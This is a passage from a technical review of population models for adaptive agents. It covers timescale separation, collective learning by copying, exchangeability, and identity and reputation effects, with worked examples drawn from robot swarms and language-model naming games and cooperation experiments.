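For ε = 0.25 the limit is 0.91, so agents that never forget (γ = 1) drift away from equal use, while agents with γ = 0.8 return to it. These results come from calculations for very small groups, so they do not show how well such equations would predict the behavior of a large group.

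Early luck can also have a permanent effect. Suppose an agent begins with one token for A and one for B. It repeatedly draws a token at random, takes the matching action, and puts the token back with another of the same kind. If its first choice is A, its chance of choosing A next is two thirds, which is also its expected long-run share of A choices. Later experience does not cancel this advantage on average, because each new token changes the proportions less than the one before. Agents that start out identical end up with different fixed preferences, and all long-run shares between 0 and 100% are equally likely.

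In a large group of such agents, half choose A at any time, so an equation for the average would seem to fit perfectly. But the equation could not predict how the group would respond if an experimenter removed every agent that had just chosen B. Two thirds of the remaining agents would choose A next time, because most of the removed agents preferred B. Memoryless agents with a 50% chance of either choice would still split evenly.

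### Agents that keep notes or are retrained

The language models in these experiments remember records in a fixed format and forget them after a few encounters. An agent that writes its own notes has neither limit. Even a 100-word note with a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10^300 possible versions, so two agents will almost never have the same note. The notes could in principle be part of the state, but then almost every state would contain either one agent or none. Lerman similarly limits the Markov description to simple robots, excluding those that plan, reason or use abstract representations.

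A population model can still work if the notes affect behaviour through only a few features, such as which word an agent has noted it should use. The modeller can then use these features as states, but must check both conditions for merging, that agents with the same features behave alike and that their notes change in the same way after the same experience. If either fails, the modeller can still simulate every agent with its own notes, but this requires running the language model for every decision.

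Retraining changes the policy for every memory, so the model needs a new table, and a quick test of the agent's initial preferences cannot replace it. Without memories, the four language models that Flint and colleagues tested had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his". But groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents agreed on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents agreed on "his". A retrained language model could likewise appear unchanged when tested alone but lead a group to a different outcome.

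If all the agents receive the same update at known times, the modeller can measure a new table after each update and use it until the next. But if each agent trains on its own encounters, the agents end up with different tables, and the list of memory states no longer describes them.

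## When learning is slow enough to be treated as frozen

Putting memory into the state lets a population model include learning, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. If agents learn slowly, there is a cheaper method. The modeller works out where the group would settle if nobody were learning, then lets the agents' rules drift and the settled state move with them. This relies on timescale separation, which means that the group settles much faster than its members learn. A simple measure of it is the ratio

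ε = settling time / learning time.

The settling time is how long the head counts take to recover from a small disturbance if no agent's rule changes. The learning time is how long the agents take to change their transition rates substantially. The ratio of settling time to learning time is ε. A group that settles in 10 minutes and learns over 1,000 minutes has ε = 0.01, so its agents' rules hardly change while it settles. If ε is 1 or more, the rules change before the group settles.

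### Solving for the group first

Suppose that agents join a feeding site at rate γ and leave it at rate α. The fraction x at the site follows

dx/dt = γ(1 − x) − αx.

The agents also learn to avoid crowding. They share the same leaving rate, which rises while more than half of them are at the site and falls otherwise:

dα/dt = k(x − ½).

The first step is to hold α fixed. The group then settles at x = γ/(γ + α), in a time of about 1/(γ + α). The second step is to put this value into the learning equation, which gives

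dα/dt = k[γ/(γ + α) − ½].

The head counts no longer appear, so there is now one equation instead of two. The leaving rate drifts until it equals γ, at which point half the group is at the site.

Some groups never settle on one value. Small ant colonies, for example, can keep flipping between two food sources. The modeller then averages the right-hand side of the learning equation over the fluctuations, which works only if the ants take much longer to learn than the time between flips.

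In the feeding example, we can check the method against the full pair of equations. Near the final balance, the settling time is 1/(2γ) and the learning time is 4γ/k. The full equations approach the balance 1% faster than the reduced equation if ε = 0.01, and 13% faster if ε = 0.1. Above ε = 1/4, the group swings back and forth around the balance, which the reduced equation cannot reproduce.

### What the two-timescale theorem guarantees

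In *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, Borkar (1997) analysed this kind of reduction for algorithms. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes the typical use, in which each step of an outer calculation needs the result of an inner one. A programmer can run both at once, with smaller steps for the outer calculation, instead of waiting for the inner one to finish.

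Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem for a fast variable x and a slow variable y:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n)[g(x(n), y(n)) + noise].

In a population model, x would be the head counts and y the policies. The functions h and g give the average direction of each step, and a(n) and b(n) are the step sizes. The theorem needs several conditions:

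- The step sizes a(n) and b(n) each add up to infinity, so neither variable runs out of steps before it arrives. Their squares add up to a finite number, so the effect of the noise dies away. The ratio b(n)/a(n) shrinks to zero.
- For every fixed y, the fast variable has a single stable settled state. This state changes at most in proportion to y.
- With x at its settled state, the slow variable also has a single stable end point, which it reaches from any start.
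- The functions h and g change at most in proportion to x and y, and the noise averages zero at each step and has limited variance.
- Both variables stay bounded. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers widely consider this hard to prove.

Under these conditions, y converges to its end point and x to the matching settled state with probability 1. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) uses step sizes that shrink as n^(−2/3) for x and 1/n for y, which meet the first condition. The ratio of y's step size to x's is 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after a million.

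Groups of animals or robots rarely learn in ever smaller steps. Ants do not recruit this way, and many learning programs use a constant step size. With constant steps, noise keeps both variables moving around their end points, and the ratio of the step sizes stays fixed. *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) excludes even step sizes whose ratio tends to a positive constant, because the process would then have only one timescale. A small constant ratio can still give a good approximation, as in the feeding example, but the error no longer shrinks to zero.

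Requiring a single settled state also rules out many groups. A swarm that uses cross-inhibition can settle on a majority for either option, so its policy alone does not determine its head counts. Borkar extends the analysis to such cases, but the result allows several possible drifts for the slow variable and does not determine which one it follows. A modeller would have to track which majority the group currently has.

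### A population that learns by copying

Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, used timescale separation to derive equations for agents that learn from each other. The agents represent simple microrobots, and each has a physical state, a memory and a policy. In the first example, the state is a fluctuating velocity and the policy is the agent's mobility q, which determines how fast a given force moves it. The memory m is a running average of the agent's velocity g along the force:

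dm/dt = (g − m)/τ,

where τ is the memory time.

The population's task is to reach an average velocity of 2 under a force of 1, so the right mobility is 2. An agent's reward is highest when its memory matches the target:

R = −(m − 2)².

Neighbouring agents compare rewards in pairs. Agent i becomes the teacher of agent j with probability

½[1 + tanh(c(R_i − R_j))],

where c sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. Otherwise, j teaches i. The student copies the teacher's policy and also its memory, so that its reward fits the new policy immediately. Policies also undergo small random changes, which Jung and colleagues call mutations.

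The model therefore has three clocks. In the first test, the velocity fluctuates over 0.1 time units, the memory averages over 1 unit, and learning takes at least 25. Jung and colleagues average over the physical states first and then over the memories, which leaves an equation for φ(q), the distribution of policies:

∂φ/∂t = κ[r(q) − r̄]φ + D ∂²φ/∂q².

Here κ is an effective copying rate that combines how often agents compare rewards with how strongly the comparison affects who teaches. D is the mutation strength. The effective reward r(q) is the average reward of agents with policy q, and r̄ is its average over the population. A policy spreads if its effective reward is above average.

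The effective reward can favour behaviour that the designer did not ask for. Averaging (m − 2)² over agents with the same policy gives the squared error of their average memory plus the variance of their memories. Therefore

r(q) = −(average memory − 2)² − (variance of memory).

Agents whose velocity fluctuates less earn more reward on average. When Jung and colleagues also let agents adjust the strength of their random propulsion, the agents reduced it almost to zero, although the reward function had no term for it.

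The team made several approximations to derive these equations from the agents' rules. They treated the two agents in a pair as statistically independent, which is the mean-field approximation again. They replaced the tanh with a straight line, which is accurate only if c is small. They also assumed that memories and policies have bell-shaped distributions. This has some justification for memories, because each one averages many fluctuations, but for policies it is mainly a convenience.

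With these closures, the average policy q̄ and its variance V across the population follow

dq̄/dt = −λ(q̄ − q*)V

dV/dt = −λV² + 2D,

where q* is the policy with the highest effective reward and λ is proportional to κ. The average policy changes at a rate proportional to V, because agents can only copy a better policy if somebody has one. The learning time is therefore not a fixed property of an agent. In the first test λ was 0.04, and a population that started with V = 1 learned over about 1/(λV) = 25 time units. A population of identical agents first had to wait for mutations to create variety, and its learning time was 1/√(2Dλ), or about 1,100 units. The theory closely matched simulations of 16,000 agents in both cases.

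A second example shows that clear separation does not guarantee that agents reach their target. The task was the same, but an agent's random motion now increased with its mobility. The best policy became

q* = 2 − T/(2τ),

where T measures the strength of the random motion. For T = 0.1 and τ = 1, this is 1.95 instead of 2. Agents accept a small average error in return for steadier rewards, and a longer memory reduces the error. Simulations of 2,000 agents agreed with the formula.

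### When copying catches up with memory

Jung and colleagues then repeated the first task with copying rates of 0.2, 1 and 5 and a memory time of 1. The agents started with accurate memories and learned quickly at first. Later, an agent whose memory happened to be near 2 was likely to become a teacher, whatever its mobility, and its students copied the misleading memory along with the policy. Memories across the population moved towards the target even where policies had not. The agents' own measurements started to correct this only after about one memory time.

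At the highest copying rate, even the corrected theory did not match the simulations. Results varied widely between runs, and the average policy still missed the target after 5,000 time units. Some populations split into two clusters with different policies, which a single bell-shaped distribution cannot represent.

In the second task, the theory worked better with overlapping clocks. With T = 1 and slow copying, the best mobility is 1.5. The formula for overlapping clocks predicts a lower best mobility, about 1.1 at a copying rate of 1 and about 0.7 at a rate of 10. Simulations confirmed the predicted final policies, but at the highest rate the population learned more slowly than the theory predicted.

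The harm depended on what the students copied. When they copied only the policy and kept their own memories, the final policy no longer changed with the copying rate. Learning was fastest at a copying rate of about 1 and slower at higher rates. A modeller who knows only that two timescales overlap cannot tell whether the population will miss its target or just take longer to reach it.

All these comparisons are between equations and simulations. The model leaves out collisions and correlations between nearby agents. It also assumes that rewards affect the choice of teacher only weakly, whereas in many robot experiments the better performer almost always teaches. Jung and colleagues expect motion, memory and learning to overlap in real swarms, so that a policy's reward could depend on the swarm's history.

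Learning can also be too slow. In *Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter*, Jung, Ozawa and Bertin (2025) found that with mutations, the learning time multiplied by the final variance of policies equals 1/λ. Making mutations four times as strong halves the learning time but doubles the variance. They also simulated swimmers crossing a region where the target speed rose and fell. If learning takes as long as crossing one full cycle of the target, their formula predicts that the swimmers' speed varies only 16% as much as the target. If learning takes a twentieth as long, it varies 95% as much. The simulations agreed well with the formula. Learning therefore has to be slow compared with the memory but fast compared with changes in the surroundings.

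### Slowing near a tipping point

Learning can change ε even if the agents keep learning at the same speed, because it changes the rules that determine the settling time. In the recruitment example, dx/dt = s x(1 − x), the group settles on A if s is positive, and the fraction still supporting B eventually decays as e^(−st). Settling takes about 1/s, which is 10 minutes at s = 0.1 per minute and 1,000 minutes at s = 0.001 per minute. If the agents learn over 100 minutes, ε is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

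The value s = 0 is a tipping point, where a settled state appears, disappears or loses stability. Groups react slowly near such points because the flows in opposite directions almost cancel. In the honeybee equations with two sites of value 5, the tipping point is a stop-signal strength of 0.87. A small lead for one site grows by a factor of e in about 6 time units at a strength of 2, but takes more than 200 to do so at 0.9.

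This slowing contributed to the failed forecast in the earlier example where B's supporters learned to ignore A's recruiters. They learned over 20 minutes, and the settling time was initially 10 minutes. After 44 minutes, the fall in s had lengthened the settling time to 90 minutes and raised ε from 0.5 to 4.5.

Even very slow learning can carry a group past a tipping point before it reacts. Suppose that A has 99% of the agents when s reaches zero, and that s then keeps falling by 0.0001 every minute. The two-step method moves the whole group to B as soon as s is negative. In the rate equation, A loses its majority only when

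½ × 0.0001 × t² = ln 99,

or after about five hours, when s has reached −0.03. If the agents learn 100 times more slowly, A loses its majority at s = −0.003, which is much closer to the tipping point. But the delay is ten times as long, about 50 hours.

In a small group, the switch may never happen. If one per cent of a group of 100 supports B, B has a single supporter. If that agent joins A before s turns negative, nobody is left to recruit others to B, however strong B's advantage becomes.

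### Learning at every exchange

In a naming game between language models, learning happens on the same timescale as the group dynamics, because the group's agreement consists of the memories that agents acquire at every exchange. If these memories were frozen, the group's agreement could not change, so the state of the mean-field or rate-equation model has to include them.

The two-step method can still handle slow changes in the models' weights. In the earlier model with 1,365 memory states, a GPT-4o group that has agreed on "her" recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of 0.77, or in about 1.3 encounters per agent. If its owner retrained the agents gradually over several hundred encounters, the modeller could treat the weights as frozen while the group settled. The same schedule could be too fast for the Llama 3.1 groups that chose between "old" and "young", because their recovery rate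 near agreement on "old" was almost zero.

### Fast and slow learners in one group

The average learning time can be long even when a minority of agents learns quickly. If 10% of agents learn over 5 minutes and the rest over 1,000, the average learning time is about 900 minutes, while the average learning rate corresponds to a time of about 48 minutes, and no agent learns over either of these times.

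A few fast learners can change the outcome for the whole group. In the recruitment example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, suppose that a fraction f of the agents start at B and quickly learn to refuse A's recruiters. They stay at B and keep recruiting for it, so

dx/dt = x[(a − b)(1 − x) − a f].

With f = 0.1, A's share stops at 70% instead of rising to 100%. The modeller can correct for this by treating the fast learners as a separate type that has already learned and freezing the rules of everyone else. Neither treatment works for agents whose learning time is close to the group's settling time.

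The same agent may also learn at different speeds in different directions. In the main simulation of ants with changing thresholds, practice lowered a threshold up to ten times as fast as disuse raised it. A modeller who watched only idle ants would overestimate how much slower learning is than the group's other dynamics.

### Checking the separation

Where learning can be switched off, as when a programmer fixes a robot's parameters or a user stops retraining a language model, a modeller can test directly whether it is slow enough to be treated as frozen by switching it off partway through a run. If the head counts then change only by random scatter, the group had already adjusted to its agents' current rules. If they keep moving in the same direction in repeated runs, the group was lagging behind those rules.

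In the feeding example with ε = 0.1, a group with 60% of its agents at the site would drop by about one percentage point after learning stopped. With 100 agents, the scatter in a single run is about five points, so detecting the drop would take roughly 150 runs. A lag that small does not matter for most purposes, and one large enough to matter would show up in far fewer runs.

With learning off, the modeller can move a tenth of the agents to another option and time the group's recovery. If the group settles in a different state, it has more than one settled state, and the simple two-step method does not apply. To measure the learning time, the modeller can expose individual agents to constant conditions and record how soon their transition rates change. The modeller should compare the longest settling time with the shortest learning time, and include the policies that the agents are likely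 to reach later, since a group that reacts quickly at first may slow down as its members learn.

Experimenters can't switch off learning in ants, but they could test whether it is slow enough to ignore by taking two groups with the same experience and starting them with different head counts. If the groups reach the same split before their transition rates have measurably changed, it is reasonable to treat the rules as frozen for ants with that much experience.

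## Interchangeable agents and agents that track particular others

Head counts may not be enough to predict what a group does, even when its members' rules never change. For example, a robot with a fixed program may help only the robots that have helped it before. To predict its next action, a modeller needs to know which robot it will meet, not just how many robots are helpful.

### Identical, exchangeable and anonymous

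Agents are identical if they all follow the same rule. Exchangeability, the condition that swapping labels changes no probabilities, also depends on how the agents start and whom they meet. Interaction is anonymous if an agent responds to how many others do something and not to which ones do it. A well-mixed swarm of identical robots that start alike and cannot recognise each other has all three properties, but other groups have only some of them:

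| Group | Identical | Exchangeable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copying agents, two of which never meet | Yes | No | No |
| A well-mixed swarm in which a few robots, picked at random, never change their minds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of one program that start with empty memories and remember each other by name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different language models, each with a known label, that read unsigned messages | No | No | Yes |

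The robots are exchangeable only if we don't know which ones are stubborn, because robot 7 is then as likely to be stubborn as any other. The programs that remember names are exchangeable because swapping two names everywhere, including in the other programs' memories, gives an equally probable history.

### What head counts contain

There are 2,704,156 ways to place 12 of 24 agents at option A. If the agents are exchangeable, all these ways are equally likely, so the probability of the head count determines the probability of each one. Predicting the next head count from the present one also requires that interaction be anonymous and that the list of states include everything that affects an agent's behaviour. In the swarm with stubborn robots, for example, the modeller has to count those robots separately.

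According to de Finetti's theorem, if a group of exchangeable agents has no size limit, their choices between two options have the same probabilities as if someone drew a number p at random for each run and each agent then independently chose A with probability p. In the recruitment example with equally good recruiters and an even start, every run ends in consensus, so p is eventually 0 or 1, with equal probability. Each agent then has a 50% chance of being at A, but anyone who sees one agent's choice knows all the others. *Derivation of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021) notes more generally that exchangeable agents have the same probabilities but are usually not independent.

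For a finite group, de Finetti's description is only approximate. If exactly 12 of 24 agents are at A, finding one agent at A lowers the chance that the next is there from 50% to 11/23, or about 48%.

### When large groups make agents independent

A rate equation predicts a single curve, so it works only if p is the same in every run. A property called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence, ensures this. If agents start out independent, any few of them picked in advance remain nearly independent later, and they come closer to independence as the group grows. *Quantitative mean-field limit for interacting branching diffusions* (2021) gives an equivalent condition for exchangeable agents, which is that the fractions of agents in each state stop varying from run to run.

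The recruitment example shows how this works. Suppose that both options recruit at rate a and that agents start with independent opinions. From the master equation, the correlation between any two agents' opinions at time t is

1 − e^(−2at/N).

Two agents become correlated when one copies the other, directly or through intermediaries, or when both trace their opinions to the same source. This takes longer in a larger group. With a = 0.1 per minute, the correlation after 44 minutes is 31% in a group of 24, 8% in a group of 100 and 0.09% in a group of 10,000. Even in a large group, the correlation rises to 100% by the time of consensus, so propagation of chaos, like Kurtz's theorem, holds only over a period fixed in advance.

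The mean-field limit requires each agent's influence on any other to become small as the group grows. *Mean-field limit of non-exchangeable systems* (2021) considers agents that influence each other with unequal weights. Ordinary propagation of chaos still holds in such systems if all agents start from the same distribution and the total weight acting on each agent is the same.

Shared events can prevent independence in a group of any size. *Weak conditional propagation of chaos for systems of interacting particles* (2025) studies systems in which the same random shocks reach every member. In the limit of infinitely many members, the members are independent only once the shocks are known. For example, if all the agents in a group read the same unexpected news report, the group's response can remain unpredictable however many agents it has.

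Agents that favour particular partners can also stay correlated in large groups. An agent that listens mainly to one partner will stay correlated with that partner however large the group is. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents with memories repeatedly formed strong, lasting pairs when they could interact freely. The paper suggests such pairs may be typical of worlds without goals, and predicts broader networks where agents share a task or compete for resources.

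### How much information identity adds

If 24 agents each choose between options A and B, there are 25 possible head counts at A. Recording which agents are at A gives 2^24 configurations, or about 17 million. If each agent also holds a yes-or-no opinion of every other, there are 24 × 23 = 552 opinions and 2^552 possible patterns of opinion, a number with 167 digits.

Exchangeability barely reduces this number. Relabelling 24 agents can merge at most 24!, or about 6 × 10^23, patterns into one, which leaves more than 10^142. Adding one agent to the group adds 48 opinions, 24 held by the newcomer and 24 held about it. Including memory in the state worked for language models with a memory of five encounters, but it is infeasible here unless most of these patterns lead to the same behaviour.

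### Two groups with the same share of cooperators

Suppose that 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each agent cooperates unless it holds a grudge against its partner. An agent that suffers a defection permanently holds a grudge against that partner. There are 276 pairs, and either member of a pair can hold a grudge against the other, so there are 552 possible grudges.

In one group, both agents hold a grudge in half of the pairs, and neither does in the rest. In the other group, exactly one agent in every pair holds a grudge. Both groups have 276 grudges, so half of all choices in each group are cooperative. The groups can even match in how many grudges each agent holds, with 12 agents holding 11 and the other 12 holding 12.

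The group with mutual grudges stays at 50% cooperation forever. In the group with one-sided grudges, the wronged agent defects the next time the two meet, and its partner then holds a grudge too. Cooperation ends once every pair has met.

A mean-field model would track only g, the fraction of possible grudges that agents actually hold. If ν is the rate at which a given pair meets, treating the two grudges in a pair as independent gives

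dg/dt = ν g(1 − g).

This equation predicts that cooperation disappears in both groups. The prediction is wrong for the group with mutual grudges. For the other group, the equation predicts the correct final state but only half the true initial rate of change.

A small change in the rule reverses the outcome. Suppose an agent forms no grudge when a partner it has wronged retaliates, and drops any grudge it holds when the other agent cooperates. One-sided grudges then disappear after one meeting, and the group that had them reaches full cooperation. The group with mutual grudges stays at 50% cooperation, because neither agent in a feuding pair cooperates first.

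These differences take time to appear because they depend on the same agents meeting again. If each agent has one encounter per minute, a given pair meets about every 23 minutes in a group of 24, but only about once a week in a well-mixed group of 10,000. A head-count model can therefore be accurate over a short period in a large group, unless agents choose their partners.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tests how knowing an opponent's identity affects cooperation among 32 learning programs that choose their partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program saw its opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, and in half of the settings it also saw a code identifying the opponent. When only one past action was visible, adding the code reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. With 5 or 10 past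 actions visible, mutual cooperation stayed above 50%, and the code no longer made a statistically significant difference. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to defectors that used the codes to find unconditional cooperators and avoid programs that retaliate. With only 20 runs in each setting, the study may have missed a smaller effect of identity at the longer histories.

### Sorting agents into types

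If agents differ in kind but do not track individuals, a modeller can give each type its own head counts and equations. This works when there are few types. With two options, 24 agents divided into three types of eight have 9³ = 729 possible combinations of head counts. Twelve types of two agents have 3¹² = 531,441, and 24 types of one agent have 2²⁴, the same number as when every agent's choice is recorded separately.

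Minegishi, Feng and colleagues showed in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) that types can matter even when agents don't know who is speaking. They used a version of Tanaka's naming game, but mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each. Every agent started with 20 copies of its own model's meaningless label in memory, and each label it heard replaced the oldest one.

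The team ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often. For four families, the team ran groups of 12 larger and 12 smaller models, in which the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of trials. When the team mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, not far from the one third expected by chance.

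To explain this, the team estimated how strongly each model exaggerates the majority in its memory. With two labels, an agent whose memory contains a fraction m of one label says that label with probability

m + w m(1 − m)(2m − 1),

where w is the model's pull strength. If 60% of the memory is one label, an agent with w = 0 says it 60% of the time. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family has w = 2.52 and says it 72% of the time, while the largest has w = 3.44 and says it 77% of the time. Strong models therefore hold on to their label for longer while others are still wavering.

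For the whole group, let x_k be the average probability of saying label k, and w_k the strength of the model that started with it. The team's equation is

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²),

where one unit of τ is the 20 rounds needed to renew a memory. When all three labels are equally common, the equation predicts that the largest Gemma model's label gains about 4 percentage points per unit of τ and the smallest model's loses about 6. The largest model's label won 78% of the Gemma trials.

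The equation's predicted change in one round correlated with the measured change at 0.65 for Gemma 4, and at 0.55 and 0.57 for two families of Alibaba's Qwen models. For Gemma 4, the prediction therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation, and chance and missing factors account for the rest. Minegishi and colleagues call this comparison a test of consistency because they estimated the strengths from the same runs. They fitted only these three families, whose weights are public. For the other families, the method could not distinguish the large model from the medium one.

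The equation also assumes that a label keeps the strength of the model that started with it, although other models soon use it too. The smallest model's label won 7–9% of trials, and in these trials the group moved against the predicted direction in 28–58% of rounds. The team also tested a variant in which each agent's strength acts on whatever label it is currently using. This described the small models' wins better but no longer predicted which label would win. Giving each model its own average would avoid the assumption but would require six variables instead of two.

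Modellers also have to choose the right types. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. The agents had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude, and in each round every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. When labels showed which family each agent belonged to, the agents split into factions along those labels, although the task did not reward this. An index of how closely the factions matched the labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exact match), was between 0.18 and 0.76 in groups with labels and at most 0.08 in groups without them.

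The factions followed the labels even when the team shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the actual models, or replaced them with colours. Across the cooperative tasks, groups with labels succeeded 81% of the time and groups without them 96%. A population model of these agents therefore has to define types by the labels the agents see. Minegishi and colleagues' groups had no such labels, and the types that mattered there were the actual models.

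### Equations for networks and pairs

When agents differ mainly in how many contacts they have, a modeller can group them into degree classes, where an agent's degree is its number of contacts. Suppose that agents copy a random contact at rate a. If p_k is the fraction of agents with k contacts and x_k is the share of them at A, then

dx_k/dt = a(θ − x_k), with θ = Σ k p_k x_k / Σ k p_k.

Here θ is the chance that a random contact is at A, so well-connected agents count for more. Suppose 10% of agents have 50 contacts each and the others have five. If only the well-connected agents start at A, θ is 53%. The equations predict that every class ends up with 53% at A, whereas the well-mixed equation predicts that the overall share stays at 10%.

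Reina and colleagues used degree classes to show that groups with fewer connections can make more accurate decisions, though they take longer. But agents with the same number of contacts can occupy very different networks, as the earlier experiments with rings showed. Son and colleagues also ran their programs, without choice of partner, on networks with an average of four contacts per agent. An equation based on degree would give almost the same predictions for these networks, but mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when agents were more than 3.5 steps apart on average and could exceed 90% when they were less than 3 steps apart.

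Graph limits can represent more of the network. They start from a separate probability distribution for each agent, which *Mean-field limit of non-exchangeable systems* derives by using near-independence without exchangeability. That still leaves as many equations as agents. A graph limit then gives each agent a position u between 0 and 1 and replaces the table of who influences whom with a function W(u, v), the influence of agents at v on those at u. For agents that copy each other, the result is one equation for a curve:

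∂x(u)/∂t = a ∫ W(u, v)[x(v) − x(u)] dv.

This works best for dense networks in which no single contact has much influence. It also needs W to stay fixed or change in a known way, but agents with grudges change their network at every meeting. W can lose information that matters even about the starting network. If the grudges in the two groups above are scattered at random, then in each group, half of the possible grudges between any two large sets of agents exist. A function W that records only this density equals ½ everywhere for both groups.

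Pair equations keep the missing information by counting pairs instead of agents. Let m be the fraction of pairs with mutual grudges and o the fraction with one-sided grudges. Under the unforgiving rule,

dm/dt = ν o and do/dt = −ν o,

and the share of cooperative choices is 1 − m − o/2. With m = ½ and o = 0, it stays at 50%. With m = 0 and o = 1, it falls as ½e^(−νt). These equations give the correct average for both groups at any size, because what happens in one pair does not affect any other.

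The equations for pairs stop being self-contained if agents also react to how others treat their friends. What happens in a pair then depends on a third agent, and what happens among three can depend on a fourth. A pair has 4 possible patterns of grudges, a group of three has 64 and a group of four has 4,096. The modeller needs a closure, an approximation that cuts off this sequence. Like the mean-field approximation, it can fail if the grudges it treats as independent are related.

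### Replacing identity with a reputation score

Reputation can reduce an agent's identity to one number. If every agent has a public score of good or bad and chooses between two options, there are four states and only 2,925 possible sets of head counts for 24 agents. The counts describe the group completely if agents agree on the scores and respond to nothing else about each other. They are incomplete if agents hold private grudges. In the example above, a score based on how many others an agent would defect against would have the same distribution in both groups, although the groups' futures differ.

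Reputations can arise among identical agents without anyone designing a score. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 50 games of Avalon, in which a leader picks teams for missions and a hidden minority tries to sabotage them. The players kept their names and their notes about each other from game to game, but received new random roles each time. In the first 20 games, the notes contained 76 positive descriptions of the player called Alice and 29 of the one called Eve. In the remaining games, the two players with the best reputations joined 46% more approved teams than the two with the worst, or 38% more when Ellawela excluded leaders who picked themselves.

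A single score would miss part of what the players knew. They called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games he had played on the good side and never after games he had played as a saboteur. The experiment followed only one series of 50 games with these players, so it can't separate the effect of reputation from that of names or early luck.

In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation sustained cooperation among language models significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. Adding information about how a partner's own partners had behaved made cooperation slightly less likely. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. A modeller therefore has to measure how the models respond to each reputation score instead of assuming that better scores bring more cooperation.

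*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that separate these kinds of information. In one setting, an agent plays 30 rounds against the same opponent. In another, it plays a single round against a stranger with a high, medium or low public score. In a third, five agents play each other in every pair but see only anonymous totals of choices from earlier matches. Comparing the settings could show whether a model of the agents needs to track each pair's history, individual scores or only total counts of choices.

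### Planning models that assume anonymity

A planner facing many other agents can plan with much less computation if it needs to know only how many of them take each action. *Decentralized Stochastic Planning with Anonymity in Interactions* (Varakantham, Adulyasak and Jaillet, 2014) builds this assumption into the rewards and transition probabilities of a planning model. *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2017) extends the idea to a planner that observes its surroundings imperfectly and faces several types of agent.

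Their main example is a police force that must decide where to send two units of riot police among three protest sites. Each protester is either peaceful or disruptive and has four possible actions. Anonymity means that swapping the actions of two protesters of the same type changes neither the police force's reward nor the probabilities of what happens next and what the police observe. The police then need only the numbers of peaceful and disruptive protesters who go to each site. For 1,000 protesters, this leaves about half a million combinations, compared with 4^1,000 possible lists of individual actions.

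The original method took 2,480 seconds to plan three steps ahead with five protesters. Using anonymity alone reduced this to 24 seconds, and also ignoring actions irrelevant to a given site reduced it to 18 seconds. All three methods found plans of equal value. Earlier methods for this kind of planning had handled at most five agents in total. By also discarding poor plans early, Sonu and colleagues planned four steps ahead with 2,000 protesters in just under six hours.

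These results show that the calculation is fast and exact within the model, but the crowds were simulated. The savings shrink as the number of types grows. The planner keeps a separate prediction for each protester, which requires assumptions about how protesters reason. It treats those predictions as independent once the state of the protest is known, so it cannot directly represent a faction that acts together or protesters who follow a particular leader. Sonu and colleagues suggest adding models that predict the joint behaviour of such agents, but then the planner again needs information about which protesters belong together.

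## Agents that predict one another

The police planner in the previous section needed assumptions about how protesters reason. Protesters may also choose a site by guessing where the police and other protesters will go. A population model then needs to include agents' expectations as well as head counts, because agents act on what they expect one another to do.

An agent that only reacts uses what others are doing now. Suppose that the agents in the earlier feeding example leave faster when the site is crowded. The fraction x at the site then follows

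dx/dt = γ(1 − x) − α(x)x.

This equation is self-contained because the joining rate γ is constant and the leaving rate α depends only on x. Suppose instead that agents leave when they expect a crowd an hour from now. The leaving rate becomes α(e), where e is the fraction they expect, and the head counts do not determine e. A sensible value of e depends on when the others will leave, which depends on what they expect, and so on.

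The recruitment example also led to an endless sequence of unknowns, but the agents' rules determined all of them, and a closure only had to approximate them. When agents predict one another, the modeller has to add a theory of how they form beliefs.

Some forecasts use only memory, which the modeller can include in the model's state. For example, an agent might expect next week's crowd to equal the average of the last four weeks. An experimenter can test whether agents look further ahead by announcing a change before making it. Agents that only react will carry on as before until the change happens.

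### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a problem in which a forecast turns out wrong if everyone shares it. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar named after El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. People know only the attendance in past weeks, and each goes if they expect fewer than 60 to come.

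All 100 people go if they all believe a forecast of 35, and nobody goes if they all believe a forecast of 80. Suppose 35 people came last week, and each week everyone expects the same attendance as the week before. Attendance is then 100, then 0, then 100 again, and the forecast is wrong every time.

Different forecasts can produce a moderate crowd. Arthur lists seven possible rules, including last week's number, its mirror image around 50, and the number from five weeks ago. Applied to the same sample history, four of the rules give forecasts below 60 people and three give forecasts above 60. If equal numbers of people used each rule, about 57 would go.

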